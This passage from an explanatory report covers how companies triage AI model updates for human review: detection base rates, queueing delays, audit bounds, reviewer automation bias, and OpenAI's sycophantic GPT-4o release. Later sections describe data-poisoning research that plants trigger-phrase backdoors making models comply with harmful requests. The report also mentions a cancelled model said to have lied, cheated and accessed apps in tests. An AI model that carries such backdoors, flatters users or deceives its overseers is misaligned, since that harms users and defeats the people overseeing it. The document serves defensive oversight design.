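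The checks flag 5 × 0.562 = 2.8 harmful updates on average, and 995 × 0.01 = 10 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore receive about 13 updates, each with a 22% chance of being harmful. The other 987 include 2.2 harmful ones, or about 114 a year, so a cleared update has a 0.22% chance of being harmful.

The next table varies the assumptions. The same agent achieved the 6.2% detection rate when Egler and colleagues allowed no false positives, and the 60.1% rate when they allowed a false positive rate of 5%. The last row is hypothetical.

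| Harmful updates per 1,000 | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful updates flagged | Harmless updates flagged | Harmful share of flags | Harmful updates cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.2% | 1% | 2.8 | 10 | 22% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 1% | 1.1 | 10 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 50 | 56.2% | 1% | 28 | 10 | 75% | 22 |
| 5 | 6.2% | 0% | 0.3 | 0 | 100% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 60.1% | 5% | 3.0 | 50 | 6% | 2.0 |
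| 5 | 56.2% | 10% | 2.8 | 100 | 3% | 2.2 |

Almost all updates are harmless in every row, so the number of false alarms hardly depends on the base rate. The same check can therefore be right about three in four flags at one company and one in ten at another. False alarms also grow with volume. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm in 100 harmless actions but 10,000 in a million.

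A more sensitive check can lead reviewers to see fewer harmful updates. At the 5% false positive rate, the checks flag about 53 updates for 40 review slots. If reviewers picked 40 of them at random, they would see 2.3 harmful updates, compared with 2.8 at the 1% rate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar decline in a simulation that assumed reviewers tire. Reviewing the highest-scoring updates first avoids most of the problem, because the 40 extra updates flagged at the 5% rate include only 0.2 harmful ones.

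The 1% rate is uncertain because it is based on only five benign models. If the true rate were 10%, the 40 slots would cover fewer than half of the flagged updates. A company should measure the false positive rate on its own updates before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

### Ranking the queue

When more updates qualify for review than reviewers can handle, the company can subtract the right side of the routing rule from the left for each update and review those with the largest differences first. The table shows this calculation for the two products.

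| Update | Chance of harm | Loss a review prevents | Cost of the review, including mistaken blocks | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, medical chatbot | 22% | $396,000 | $2,100 | $394,000 |
| Cleared, medical chatbot | 0.22% | $4,000 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| Flagged, emoji model | 22% | $990 | $580 | $410 |
| Cleared, emoji model | 0.22% | $10 | $600 | −$590 |

The medical update that looks clean ranks above the emoji update that looks suspicious, even though the medical update is 100 times less likely to cause harm. If reviews take different amounts of time, the company should rank them by net value per hour. A review worth $4,000 that takes four hours should come before one worth $6,000 that takes 20 hours.

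In the weekly example, the 13 flagged updates leave 27 slots. Suppose 20 of the 987 cleared updates are high-tier, like the medical one, and the rest are like the emoji one. The company could ignore the tiers and use all 27 slots for random audits, or it could review the 20 high-tier updates and use the other seven slots for audits. The comparison assumes that harmful updates are equally common in both groups.

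| Use of the 27 slots | Harmful updates reviewed in a year | Damage those updates could do | Random audits in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 random audits | 3.1 | $140,000 | 1,404 |
| 20 high-tier updates and 7 random audits | 3.1 | $4.6 million | 364 |

Under both options, reviewers see about three of the 114 harmful updates that the checks clear in a year, but reviewing high-tier updates covers over 30 times as much potential damage. In the first option, an average random audit costs $500 and covers about $100 of expected damage. Random audits stop very little harm, so the company has to justify them by what it learns about the updates that humans don't review.

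### What a clean audit record proves

Let q be the share of harmful updates in the unreviewed stream. The chance that n random audits find none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. This chance falls to 5% when nq is about 3. After n clean audits, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is below about 3/n.

Seven audits a week make 364 a year. If all of them are clean, q is probably below 0.82%, but up to eight harmful updates a week could still be getting through. In the example, about two a week get through, and the company would have a 45% chance of a year with only clean audits. With 27 audits a week, a year of clean audits would lower the limit to 0.21%, or about two harmful updates a week.

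A small audit programme is more likely to detect a large leak of harmful updates than a small one. If a new attack made 5% of unreviewed updates harmful, 60 audits would have about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful update. At seven audits a week, that would take almost nine weeks.

The same bound shows how much evidence the company would need before it stopped reviewing clean-looking medical updates. Reviewing such an update is worthwhile when the update's chance of causing harm is above 0.14%. To show that the chance is lower, the company would need about 2,200 reviews of these updates that find nothing wrong. At 20 reviews a week, this would take about two years, and the attacks may change in the meantime.

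The bound assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful update they examine. If they catch only 90%, the bound rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n. If they cannot detect a certain backdoor at all, a clean record is no evidence that the updates are free of it. Software should draw the sample after the checks have finished, so that the team behind an update cannot predict whether reviewers will audit it.

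Audits also reveal the checks' mistakes. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study social media platforms, which learn whether a post was harmful only if a person reviews it. Training a check only on reviewed cases leaves out its mistakes on the rest. They criticise reserving a fixed part of the staff for labelling, because this wastes staff time when the number of posts changes. Their algorithm sends a post to reviewers for labelling when the label would help future decisions, and keeps at most one such post waiting.

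That would be an efficient way to train a check, but the 3/n bound requires randomly chosen audits. The company could draw a random sample every week and postpone the reviews until a quieter week. This suits low-tier updates because the company can withdraw them within an hour, so reviewers can audit them after release.

### Why reviewers need spare time

Filling all 40 slots with approvals would use the reviewers fully but make updates wait for weeks. A simple model shows why. Suppose updates arrive at random at an average rate of a per week, and the team finishes an average of m reviews per week, with some taking longer than others. Let Pₙ be the share of time when n updates are waiting or under review. Over a long period, the queue grows from n to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 to n, so a·Pₙ = m·Pₙ₊₁. Each share is therefore a/m times the one before, and the average number of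 updates in the queue is a/(m − a). Dividing by the arrival rate gives the average time from arrival to decision, 1/(m − a) weeks.

With 40 reviews in a 40-hour week, the results are as follows.

| Arrivals per week | Share of capacity used | Average number in the queue | Average working hours to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 33 | 83% | 5 | 6 |
| 36 | 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 38 | 95% | 19 | 20 |
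| 39 | 98% | 39 | 40 |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The 13 flagged updates and 20 high-tier ones make 33 arrivals a week, and the average delay is about six hours, already longer than Cursor's five-hour release cycle. With 27 high-tier updates a week instead of 20, arrivals would average 39.8 and the delay would exceed four weeks. Seven random audits do not cause such a delay, because reviewers can postpone them whenever approvals are waiting.

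The model represents the team as one reviewer who finishes a case in an hour. Four people who each took four hours per case could not decide any case that fast, but delays would rise just as steeply near full capacity. Waits would be shorter if updates arrived at regular intervals.

Each extra review also delays the ones behind it. Going from 20 arrivals a week to 21 adds about four hours to the total waiting time for all updates. Going from 33 to 34 adds 38 hours, and going from 38 to 39 adds 800. If each hour of delay to an update costs the company $20, the extra review adds about $80 in delay costs in the first case and $760 in the second. The review of the suspicious emoji update has a net value of $410, so it is worth doing at once in a week with 20 arrivals, but in a week with 33 the company should hold the update until the queue shortens.

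*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of this kind for a language model that can answer a question itself or pass it to an expert. The system passes the question on when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the combined cost of the expert's time and the added congestion, so the threshold rises with the backlog. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could clear each question immediately, but it greatly reduced costs when questions piled up.

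The system also has to estimate how reliable the model is, and its only evidence comes from the questions that experts answer. If it overestimated the model's reliability on one kind of question, it would stop sending those questions to experts and never detect the mistake. To prevent this, Saketos and colleagues assume the lowest reliability consistent with the evidence so far. A company could likewise treat a new kind of update as risky until enough reviews have shown otherwise.

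Two of their assumptions do not suit model updates. They assume that experts never make mistakes and that the model's own answer goes out when the queue is full. Someone waiting for an answer may need one immediately, but most updates can wait. A company that released updates without human review whenever its queue was full would have the weakest review in its busiest weeks.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping the review load for each reviewer and risk tier and tracking how long approvals have been waiting. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI assistance, and reviewers did not keep up. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

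### Evidence from software changes

Meta has the best-documented system for deciding which changes need extra attention. Its diff risk score estimates how likely a code change, or "diff", is to cause a serious incident such as an outage. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of the score on 181,052 past changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. One version was a simple statistical model that used facts such as the number of files changed, the author's experience and earlier incidents in the same file. Another was a language model that was trained on earlier changes and their outcomes and read the code itself.

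| Riskiest changes held back | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the language model | Changes held back per incident caught (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

Holding back 10% of changes at random would catch about 10% of incidents, so the language model did about four times better than chance. But it missed more than half of the incidents, and about 139 of every 140 changes it held back were harmless. In the example with 1,000 updates a week, holding back 10% would send 100 updates to reviewers who have time for 40.

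Meta has used the score during code freezes, periods when it restricts changes to avoid outages. Before that, experts listed the parts of the code that were too risky to touch. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that those lists would have held back 27.3% of past changes and caught 38% of incidents. A risk model that held back the same number of changes would have caught 60.8%. During one winter freeze, Meta held back only 16% of changes. It released 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze and had 52% fewer incidents, though other differences between the two years may explain part of the improvement.

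A randomised trial gives firmer evidence about what happens after a change is flagged. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. For a random subset, the software assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to release a change without resolving the risk. This raised the share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold by 9.56% and increased reviewing time by 0.45%. The trial measured risk scores, not incidents, so it shows that people revised risky changes but not that the revisions prevented outages.

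Meta also uses the score to decide which changes need no human reviewer. In the system that Adams and colleagues describe, a change written by a person normally has to be among the safest 5% by risk score. Some automated sources with good records can use the safest 50%. A language model then checks the change and must rate it safe with high confidence. The system has examined over 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. The changes it examined caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, but Meta selected them for being low-risk, so the comparison does not show that automated review is safer than human review.

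Amazon Prime Video reports much better predictions. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 2,980 code changes, 149 of which had caused incidents. The model caught 78.8% of the changes that had caused incidents, and 92.6% of its flags were correct, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.3%. If the base rate were 0.5%, as in the weekly example, instead of the 5% in this test, only 54% of the model's flags would be correct.

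The study was small, and the team tested the model only on past changes, with a live trial still to come. The team also mixed older and newer changes in training and testing, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was classifying. On a public collection of changes to Apache software, the model caught 87.5% of the faulty ones, but only 68.9% of its flags were correct. When the team gave a language model a few examples and had it classify the Amazon changes directly, it caught about as many of the risky ones but flagged roughly a quarter of all changes.

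The 0.5% in the weekly example falls between the base rates in these two studies, 0.17% at Meta and 5% at Amazon. Those base rates are for accidents in ordinary code, so they do not measure how often model updates are harmful.

### Why planted faults are harder to predict

Meta's and Amazon's models are trained on accidental faults. These are predictable because engineers make more mistakes in complicated code and in files that have failed before. An attacker, however, can plant a fault through a small change to a quiet part of the system, using an account with a good record. The features that help the models predict accidents may then make the planted fault look safe.

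The size of a change is a poor predictor even of accidents. Kurup and colleagues found that the complexity of the code predicted incidents much better than the number of lines changed. Size can be actively misleading when data is poisoned, because a few hundred examples in a large dataset can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Accidents also supply better training data than backdoors do. An outage is obvious, and engineers trace it to the change that caused it. Abreu and colleagues could therefore train their models on records that included 1,981 past incidents. A backdoor may stay hidden for years, and until someone finds it, the company's records list the update that introduced it as harmless. A risk model trained on those records would learn to rate similar updates as safe.

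None of these studies tested planted faults, so they do not show how large the difference is. A company can still use its past failures to predict honest mistakes in model updates, for example by giving a higher risk score to changes to a reward that has caused trouble before. It should keep that score separate from signs of manipulation, such as coordinated accounts or an unexplained change in behaviour. If it averaged the two, an attacker's clean record could offset the evidence that a dataset was suspicious.

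## Getting a sound decision from human reviewers

A harmful update can reach a human reviewer and still go out, because the reviewer lacks evidence or time, or because someone else can ignore the reviewer's objections. The best-documented case among AI models is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. Most measurements of reviewers' error rates come from other fields, such as radiology and baggage screening.

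### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need to know what the update is supposed to change, since they can only recognise an unwanted change by comparing it with the intended one. They also need to know the result of each check and which faults it could not have found. A scan for coordinated accounts, for instance, can come back clean even if honest users rewarded bad answers.

Reviewers should also read some of the model's answers themselves. If a fault affects one answer in ten, a random sample of 30 answers has a 96% chance of including it. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is only 26%, so reviewers should also read the answers that the update changed most.

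All this takes time. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, gives "a tight schedule" with many cases as one reason human oversight of algorithms fails, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). If a reviewer runs out of time, the update should wait.

The reviewer should be someone who did not work on the update and does not report to anyone whose launch date depends on it. An objection should stop the release unless a named senior person overrules it in writing.

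The form below is for the batch of public chatbot ratings, after the company removed the 300 coordinated ones and trained a candidate. All the entries are invented.

| Review form | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Update** | Public chatbot, trained on 49,700 thumbs-up ratings from one week |
| **Intended change** | Shorter, clearer answers to everyday questions |
| **Must stay the same** | Investment advice, medical warnings, readiness to correct the user |
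| **Impact tier** | High, because millions of people ask about health and money |
| **First view, written before seeing any scores** | "Friendlier, but it agrees with people too easily" |
| **Data checks** | Found 300 coordinated ratings for one fund, now removed. Could not detect honest ratings of bad answers |
| **Regression tests** | 912 of 1,000 questions right, against 908 for the live version. No question measures flattery |
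| **Replay** | The fund appears in 2 of 20,000 answers, the same as in the live version. Could not reveal a rare trigger |
| **Changed answers read** | 30 random and 30 most changed. In 7 of the 60, the candidate dropped a correction that the live version made |
| **Worst example** | A user plans to stop taking blood pressure tablets because they feel well. The live version advises asking a doctor first. The candidate praises them for listening to their body |
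| **Time** | 4 hours allowed, 3.5 used |
| **Independence** | Reviewer had no part in the update and reports to a different manager |
| **Decision** | Block |
| **What would change the decision** | A version trained with less weight on the ratings that passes 200 new questions in which the user is wrong |
| **Overruled by, and why** | Nobody |

### The April 2025 update of GPT-4o

OpenAI's reviewers faced a similar choice with an update to GPT-4o, which the company released. According to OpenAI, the update combined several candidate improvements, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering users.

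Changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose a candid answer scores 2 points above a flattering one on the established rewards and 4 points below it on user ratings. If signals that favour flattery carry a share w of the total weight, the candid answer earns more reward as long as 2(1 − w) > 4w, that is, while w is below one third. Two changes that each give 20% of the weight to such signals would pass separately, but together they bring w to 40%, and the flattering answer then earns more.

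Before release, OpenAI put the candidate through automated tests, safety tests, hands-on testing by experts and a trial with a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users regardless of the truth. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

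Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

The favourable trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had also trained the model to earn good ratings. A model with the fault of flattering users would therefore tend to do better in the trial. The expert testers were the only people in the process whose judgement did not depend on what users had rewarded.

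OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Users in the trial were also more likely to return to this version each day.

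OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the model was clearly misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the restored version, from late March, was one of those that chief executive Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic.

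As with other honest mistakes, a poisoning detector had nothing to find, and the people who noticed a problem could not stop the release.

OpenAI promised to consider the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try new versions early, and publish known limitations with each update. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes. It was still unclear who had authorised the launch.

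OpenAI did hold back a later model, scrapping the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help, so the decision had a commercial cost. But because Astra's test scores were bad, it remains unclear whether testers' unease would now lead OpenAI to stop a release that had good scores.

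### Trusting the automated result too much

OpenAI's testers disagreed with the favourable measurements, but many reviewers would accept them. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated result over other available evidence. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. A person makes an omission error by overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error by following the machine's incorrect recommendation.

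In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured omission errors by students monitoring instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, the students who relied on it responded correctly 59% of the time. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

Experts make commission errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Green also cites a finding that London police officers who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged the matches correct about three times as often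 as they were.

None of these people were reviewing model updates, but a low suspicion score could mislead a reviewer in the same way as the silent flight aid. Reviewers therefore record a first view on the review form before they see any scores. Green reports evidence that people rely less on a machine's bad advice if they make their own decision first. The company can then show the reviewer the findings, such as the 300 ratings, before the score that summarises them.

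### Why people miss rare faults

People also miss more faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards.

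Signal detection theory offers two possible explanations. Observers may have become less able to tell harmful items from harmless ones, or they may have changed how much evidence they require before reporting a problem. Suppose each item gives an observer an impression of strength x, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 for harmless items, a mean of 2.5 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The observer reports a problem when x is above a threshold t. If t = 1.25, the observer misses 11% of harmful items and wrongly reports 11% of harmless ones. If t rises to 2, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 2%, even though the observer can tell the two kinds apart as well as before.

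*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the threshold accounts for most of the effect. The threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, a very large shift, while people's ability to distinguish targets did not reliably change. Professionals shifted their thresholds about as much as novices did. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower.

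The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped mammograms with known diagnoses into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, this implies that perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening go unnoticed because cancer is rare.

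Some of these misses may be easy to correct. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that people often respond too fast and catch the mistake if they can change their answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention instead. Letting reviewers withdraw an approval at any time before release would take little effort and could help with hasty decisions.

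Searching a picture for a few seconds is very different from spending half a day on a model update. The tendency to miss rare items can even reverse when people judge one item at a time and never learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues note that as harmful items become rarer, people may start to call milder ones harmful. Reviewers of model updates seldom find out whether they were right, so they might block too much. A company would have to measure whether its own reviewers block too much or too little.

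### How triage helps, and why audits are harder

Automated checks can reduce this problem by raising the share of harmful updates among those that people see. In an example based on Wolfe's experiments (WBUR, 2011), a typical searcher misses about four weapons when 20 of 40 bags contain one, but eight or nine when the same 20 bags are in a pile of 1,000.

In the example of 1,000 updates a week, 0.5% of all updates are harmful, compared with 22% of those the checks flag. Adding the 20 high-tier updates that look clean lowers the harmful share of the reviewers' queue to about 9%, still 17 times the share among all updates. Reviewers would see a harmful update almost three times a week, often enough to remember what one looks like.

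Random audits have the opposite problem, since only 0.22% of the updates that the checks clear are harmful. A team that audits seven a week would encounter a harmful one about every 15 months, and it may be of a kind that nobody on the team has seen. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

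A clean audit record proves less if auditors miss harmful updates. If auditors recognised every harmful update, a year of clean audits at seven a week would show that under 0.82% of the unreviewed stream is harmful. If they recognised only 27%, the same record would show only that under about 3% is harmful.

The company could mix unlabelled audits into the ordinary queue so that reviewers could not treat them as routine. That should prevent some careless approvals, but it may not help with unfamiliar faults. The players in the game seemed to adjust to how often each kind of target appeared, not only to how often they found any target.

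### Meta's trial of dedicated review

Triage only helps if the extra attention improves decisions. A five-week randomised trial at Meta offers some evidence. Paraspatki and colleagues used software to assign an extra reviewer to some high-risk code changes. Code authors could still release a change with an unresolved warning if they gave a reason. The table shows the effects of this dedicated review.

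| Measure | Effect of dedicated review |
|---|---|
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.09% |
| Changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Long comments from reviewers | +9% |
| All comments from reviewers | +6.18% |
| Versions written before release | +4.89% |
| Rejections by reviewers | No clear difference |
| Time reviewers spent reading | +0.97% |
| Time from first version to release | +0.45% |

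All percentages are relative to the normal procedure. Authors abandoned more changes, perhaps because reviewers' comments persuaded them, but reviewers did not reject more. Dedicated review hardly slowed releases.

The trial did not measure incidents, and authors could clear the warning by rewriting a change until its risk score fell. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been more careful simply because they saw the warning.

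Engineers complained that the software often chose the wrong reviewer, so the team built a new method and tested it for two weeks on 5,372 of the riskiest changes. The chosen reviewers commented 9.94% more and approved 7.77% more changes, and reviewers spent 10.79% more time reading. The new method had no clear effect on how many changes authors abandoned or on the final risk scores.

The team defined a good reviewer by giving 55% of the weight to past work with the author and 25% to experience with the files. This weighting helps find someone who understands an honest change, but it also favours the colleagues most likely to trust the author, which is a problem if the author might be malicious. A company that wants independent review of a high-tier update could ask one of those colleagues to explain the change, but leave the decision to someone else.

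### Green's case against required human oversight

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that these policies can do harm. They rely on people to catch the algorithms' mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people often cannot. The requirement creates a false sense of security, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who approves each result. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can blame that person.

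The same could happen with model updates. A company might accept weaker automated tests because a reviewer signs every high-tier release. If a backdoor then got through, managers could blame the reviewer, who had perhaps four hours to review the release and no way of finding the backdoor.

Green also reports contrary evidence. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline where a technical fault made the software show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Other information about each family helped them recognise bad scores. This supports giving reviewers examples of changed behaviour as well as a suspicion score.

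Another reply is that Green's argument is about poorly designed oversight. Many of the people Green describes make one quick decision after another, while a company can spend half a day reviewing an update that will reach millions of people. There is also some evidence that people can add to automated checks of AI models. In Anthropic's audit test, a researcher identified two saboteurs that the automated report had not revealed.

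These replies show that oversight can work under the right conditions, but a company would still have to show that its own review meets those conditions. Green proposes requiring agencies to provide evidence that their human oversight works before they rely on it, and to open that evidence to public review. A company could hold its review of updates to the same standard and have outside evaluators examine the evidence.

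### Measuring what reviewers add

One source of evidence is a record of reversals, the cases in which a reviewer changed what would have happened without review. For each update, the company would record the outcome the checks alone would have produced, the reviewer's decision and the results of later testing. It should also record every objection that a manager overruled. After a few years, OpenAI could use such a record to see how often its expert testers were right when they disagreed with the measurements.

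Harmful updates may be too rare for reversals to settle the question. With the rates and costs assumed earlier, reviewers would see 1,040 clean-looking high-tier updates a year. They would correctly block about two and wrongly block about 21, with a 12% chance of making no correct blocks in a given year. The two correct blocks would prevent about $4.1 million of damage, while the reviews and the mistaken blocks would cost $2.6 million. But a manager who saw only that ten in eleven blocks were mistaken might abolish the reviews.

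Planted test cases provide evidence faster. Airport security systems in many countries insert fake images of guns or explosives into scans of real luggage and tell the screener immediately afterwards that the image was a test. Authorities use the results to identify screeners who need more training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

The tests may also make people better at finding real targets. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 32 students searched for two letters that each appeared in 10% of displays. They found 68.0% of these targets in ordinary sessions and 75.6% when the researchers added planted targets, with no significant increase in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked at the target more often in the sessions with planted targets. Many other remedies have failed, including delayed responses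 and live feedback about which parts of a picture people had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets raised detection in an earlier experiment but also increased false alarms.

Feedback to reviewers needs some care. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the right answer after every item worsened the rare-target effect, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted targets, which made targets seem more common.

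To test reviewers, an engineer outside the review team could add a known fault to an ordinary model update and submit it through the normal channel. Software would prevent the update's release whatever the reviewer decided. The most informative faults are those the automated checks miss, because the company can then credit any detection to the reviewer. The company should also submit updates it knows to be harmless, to measure how often reviewers block updates without good reason.

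Suppose the company plants one faulty update a week and reviewers catch 44 of the 52 in a year. Their true detection rate for such faults is then probably between 72% and 92%, a range wide enough to affect the routing rule. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful updates, the company should block a medical update outright when its chance of harm is above 33%. If they catch only 70%, that threshold falls to 14%, and the company should block a typical flagged medical update, which has a 22% chance of harm, without sending it to a reviewer.

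The result applies only to the kinds of fault the company plants. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of two possible targets, students became better at finding that one but no better at finding the other. A company that plants only backdoors might therefore train its reviewers to look for triggers but still miss flattery.

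## How harmful changes still get through, and what limits the damage

A company with good checks and careful reviewers can still release a harmful change, because dividing the work between them creates gaps. For instance, the checks test each update separately, but users get the combined result. Researchers have tested some remedies on AI models. Others are supported by evidence from fields such as fraud detection, or only by a reasonable argument.

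### Large changes in small pieces

Suppose a company requires a person's approval for any update that makes the model refuse at least 5% fewer dangerous requests. Ten updates that each cut refusals by 1% would all go through without approval, but together they would cut refusals by almost 10%. An engineer might split a change this way to avoid a review, or ten teams might each make a small cut without knowing about the others. EU banking rules forbid deliberate splitting, but a ban like that would not prevent separate teams' cuts from adding up by accident.

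The company can compare each candidate with both the live version and the last version a person fully reviewed. The sixth cut would then bring the total to 5.9% and trigger a review, after which the count would restart. The company should total the data from each contributor in the same way, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

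Running totals also cause false alarms. Suppose each harmless update moves the refusal rate up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. After 34 updates, one week at Cursor's pace, the total has a standard deviation of 0.5% × √34, or 2.9%. The total would be at least 5% below the reference by chance at the end of about 4% of weeks. If the company went a month between full reviews, this would happen at the end of about 20% of months.

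No study has tested this remedy on model updates. The arithmetic is simple, but it covers only behaviour that the company measures.

### Updates that are harmful only together

Running totals are also reliable only if small effects add up. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found effects that did not. They took four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights and followed a common order of training, first fine-tuning on example answers and then training on preferences. In both stages they planted poisoned data with the same trigger phrase, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests.

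After the first stage, the models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, even though only 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples were poisoned. Clean preference training then brought the rate down to almost zero, but when the preference data also contained a little poison, the final model had a working backdoor. The table shows results for the smallest model, with DPO as the second stage.

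| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Harmful requests with the trigger that the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Splitting the poison helped the attack only a little here, since poisoning 1.5% of the pairs already worked most of the time. The percentages also refer to different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples differs between rows.

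The interaction was stronger when the second stage used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect by itself, and clean training again suppressed the poison from the first stage. Together, the two attacks largely succeeded in the bigger models but failed in the smallest. A clean DPO stage in between mostly prevented the effect. Two attackers with different triggers did not strengthen each other's attacks, so the danger comes mainly from one attacker who can tamper with both datasets.

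Clean data can also supply what a harmful change is missing. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told an open model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A filter kept only lists of whole numbers, so no example contained a German word. After training on these lists, a copy of the original model never answered in German.

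The team then added 100,000 ordinary lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or nobody. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as long still produced no German.

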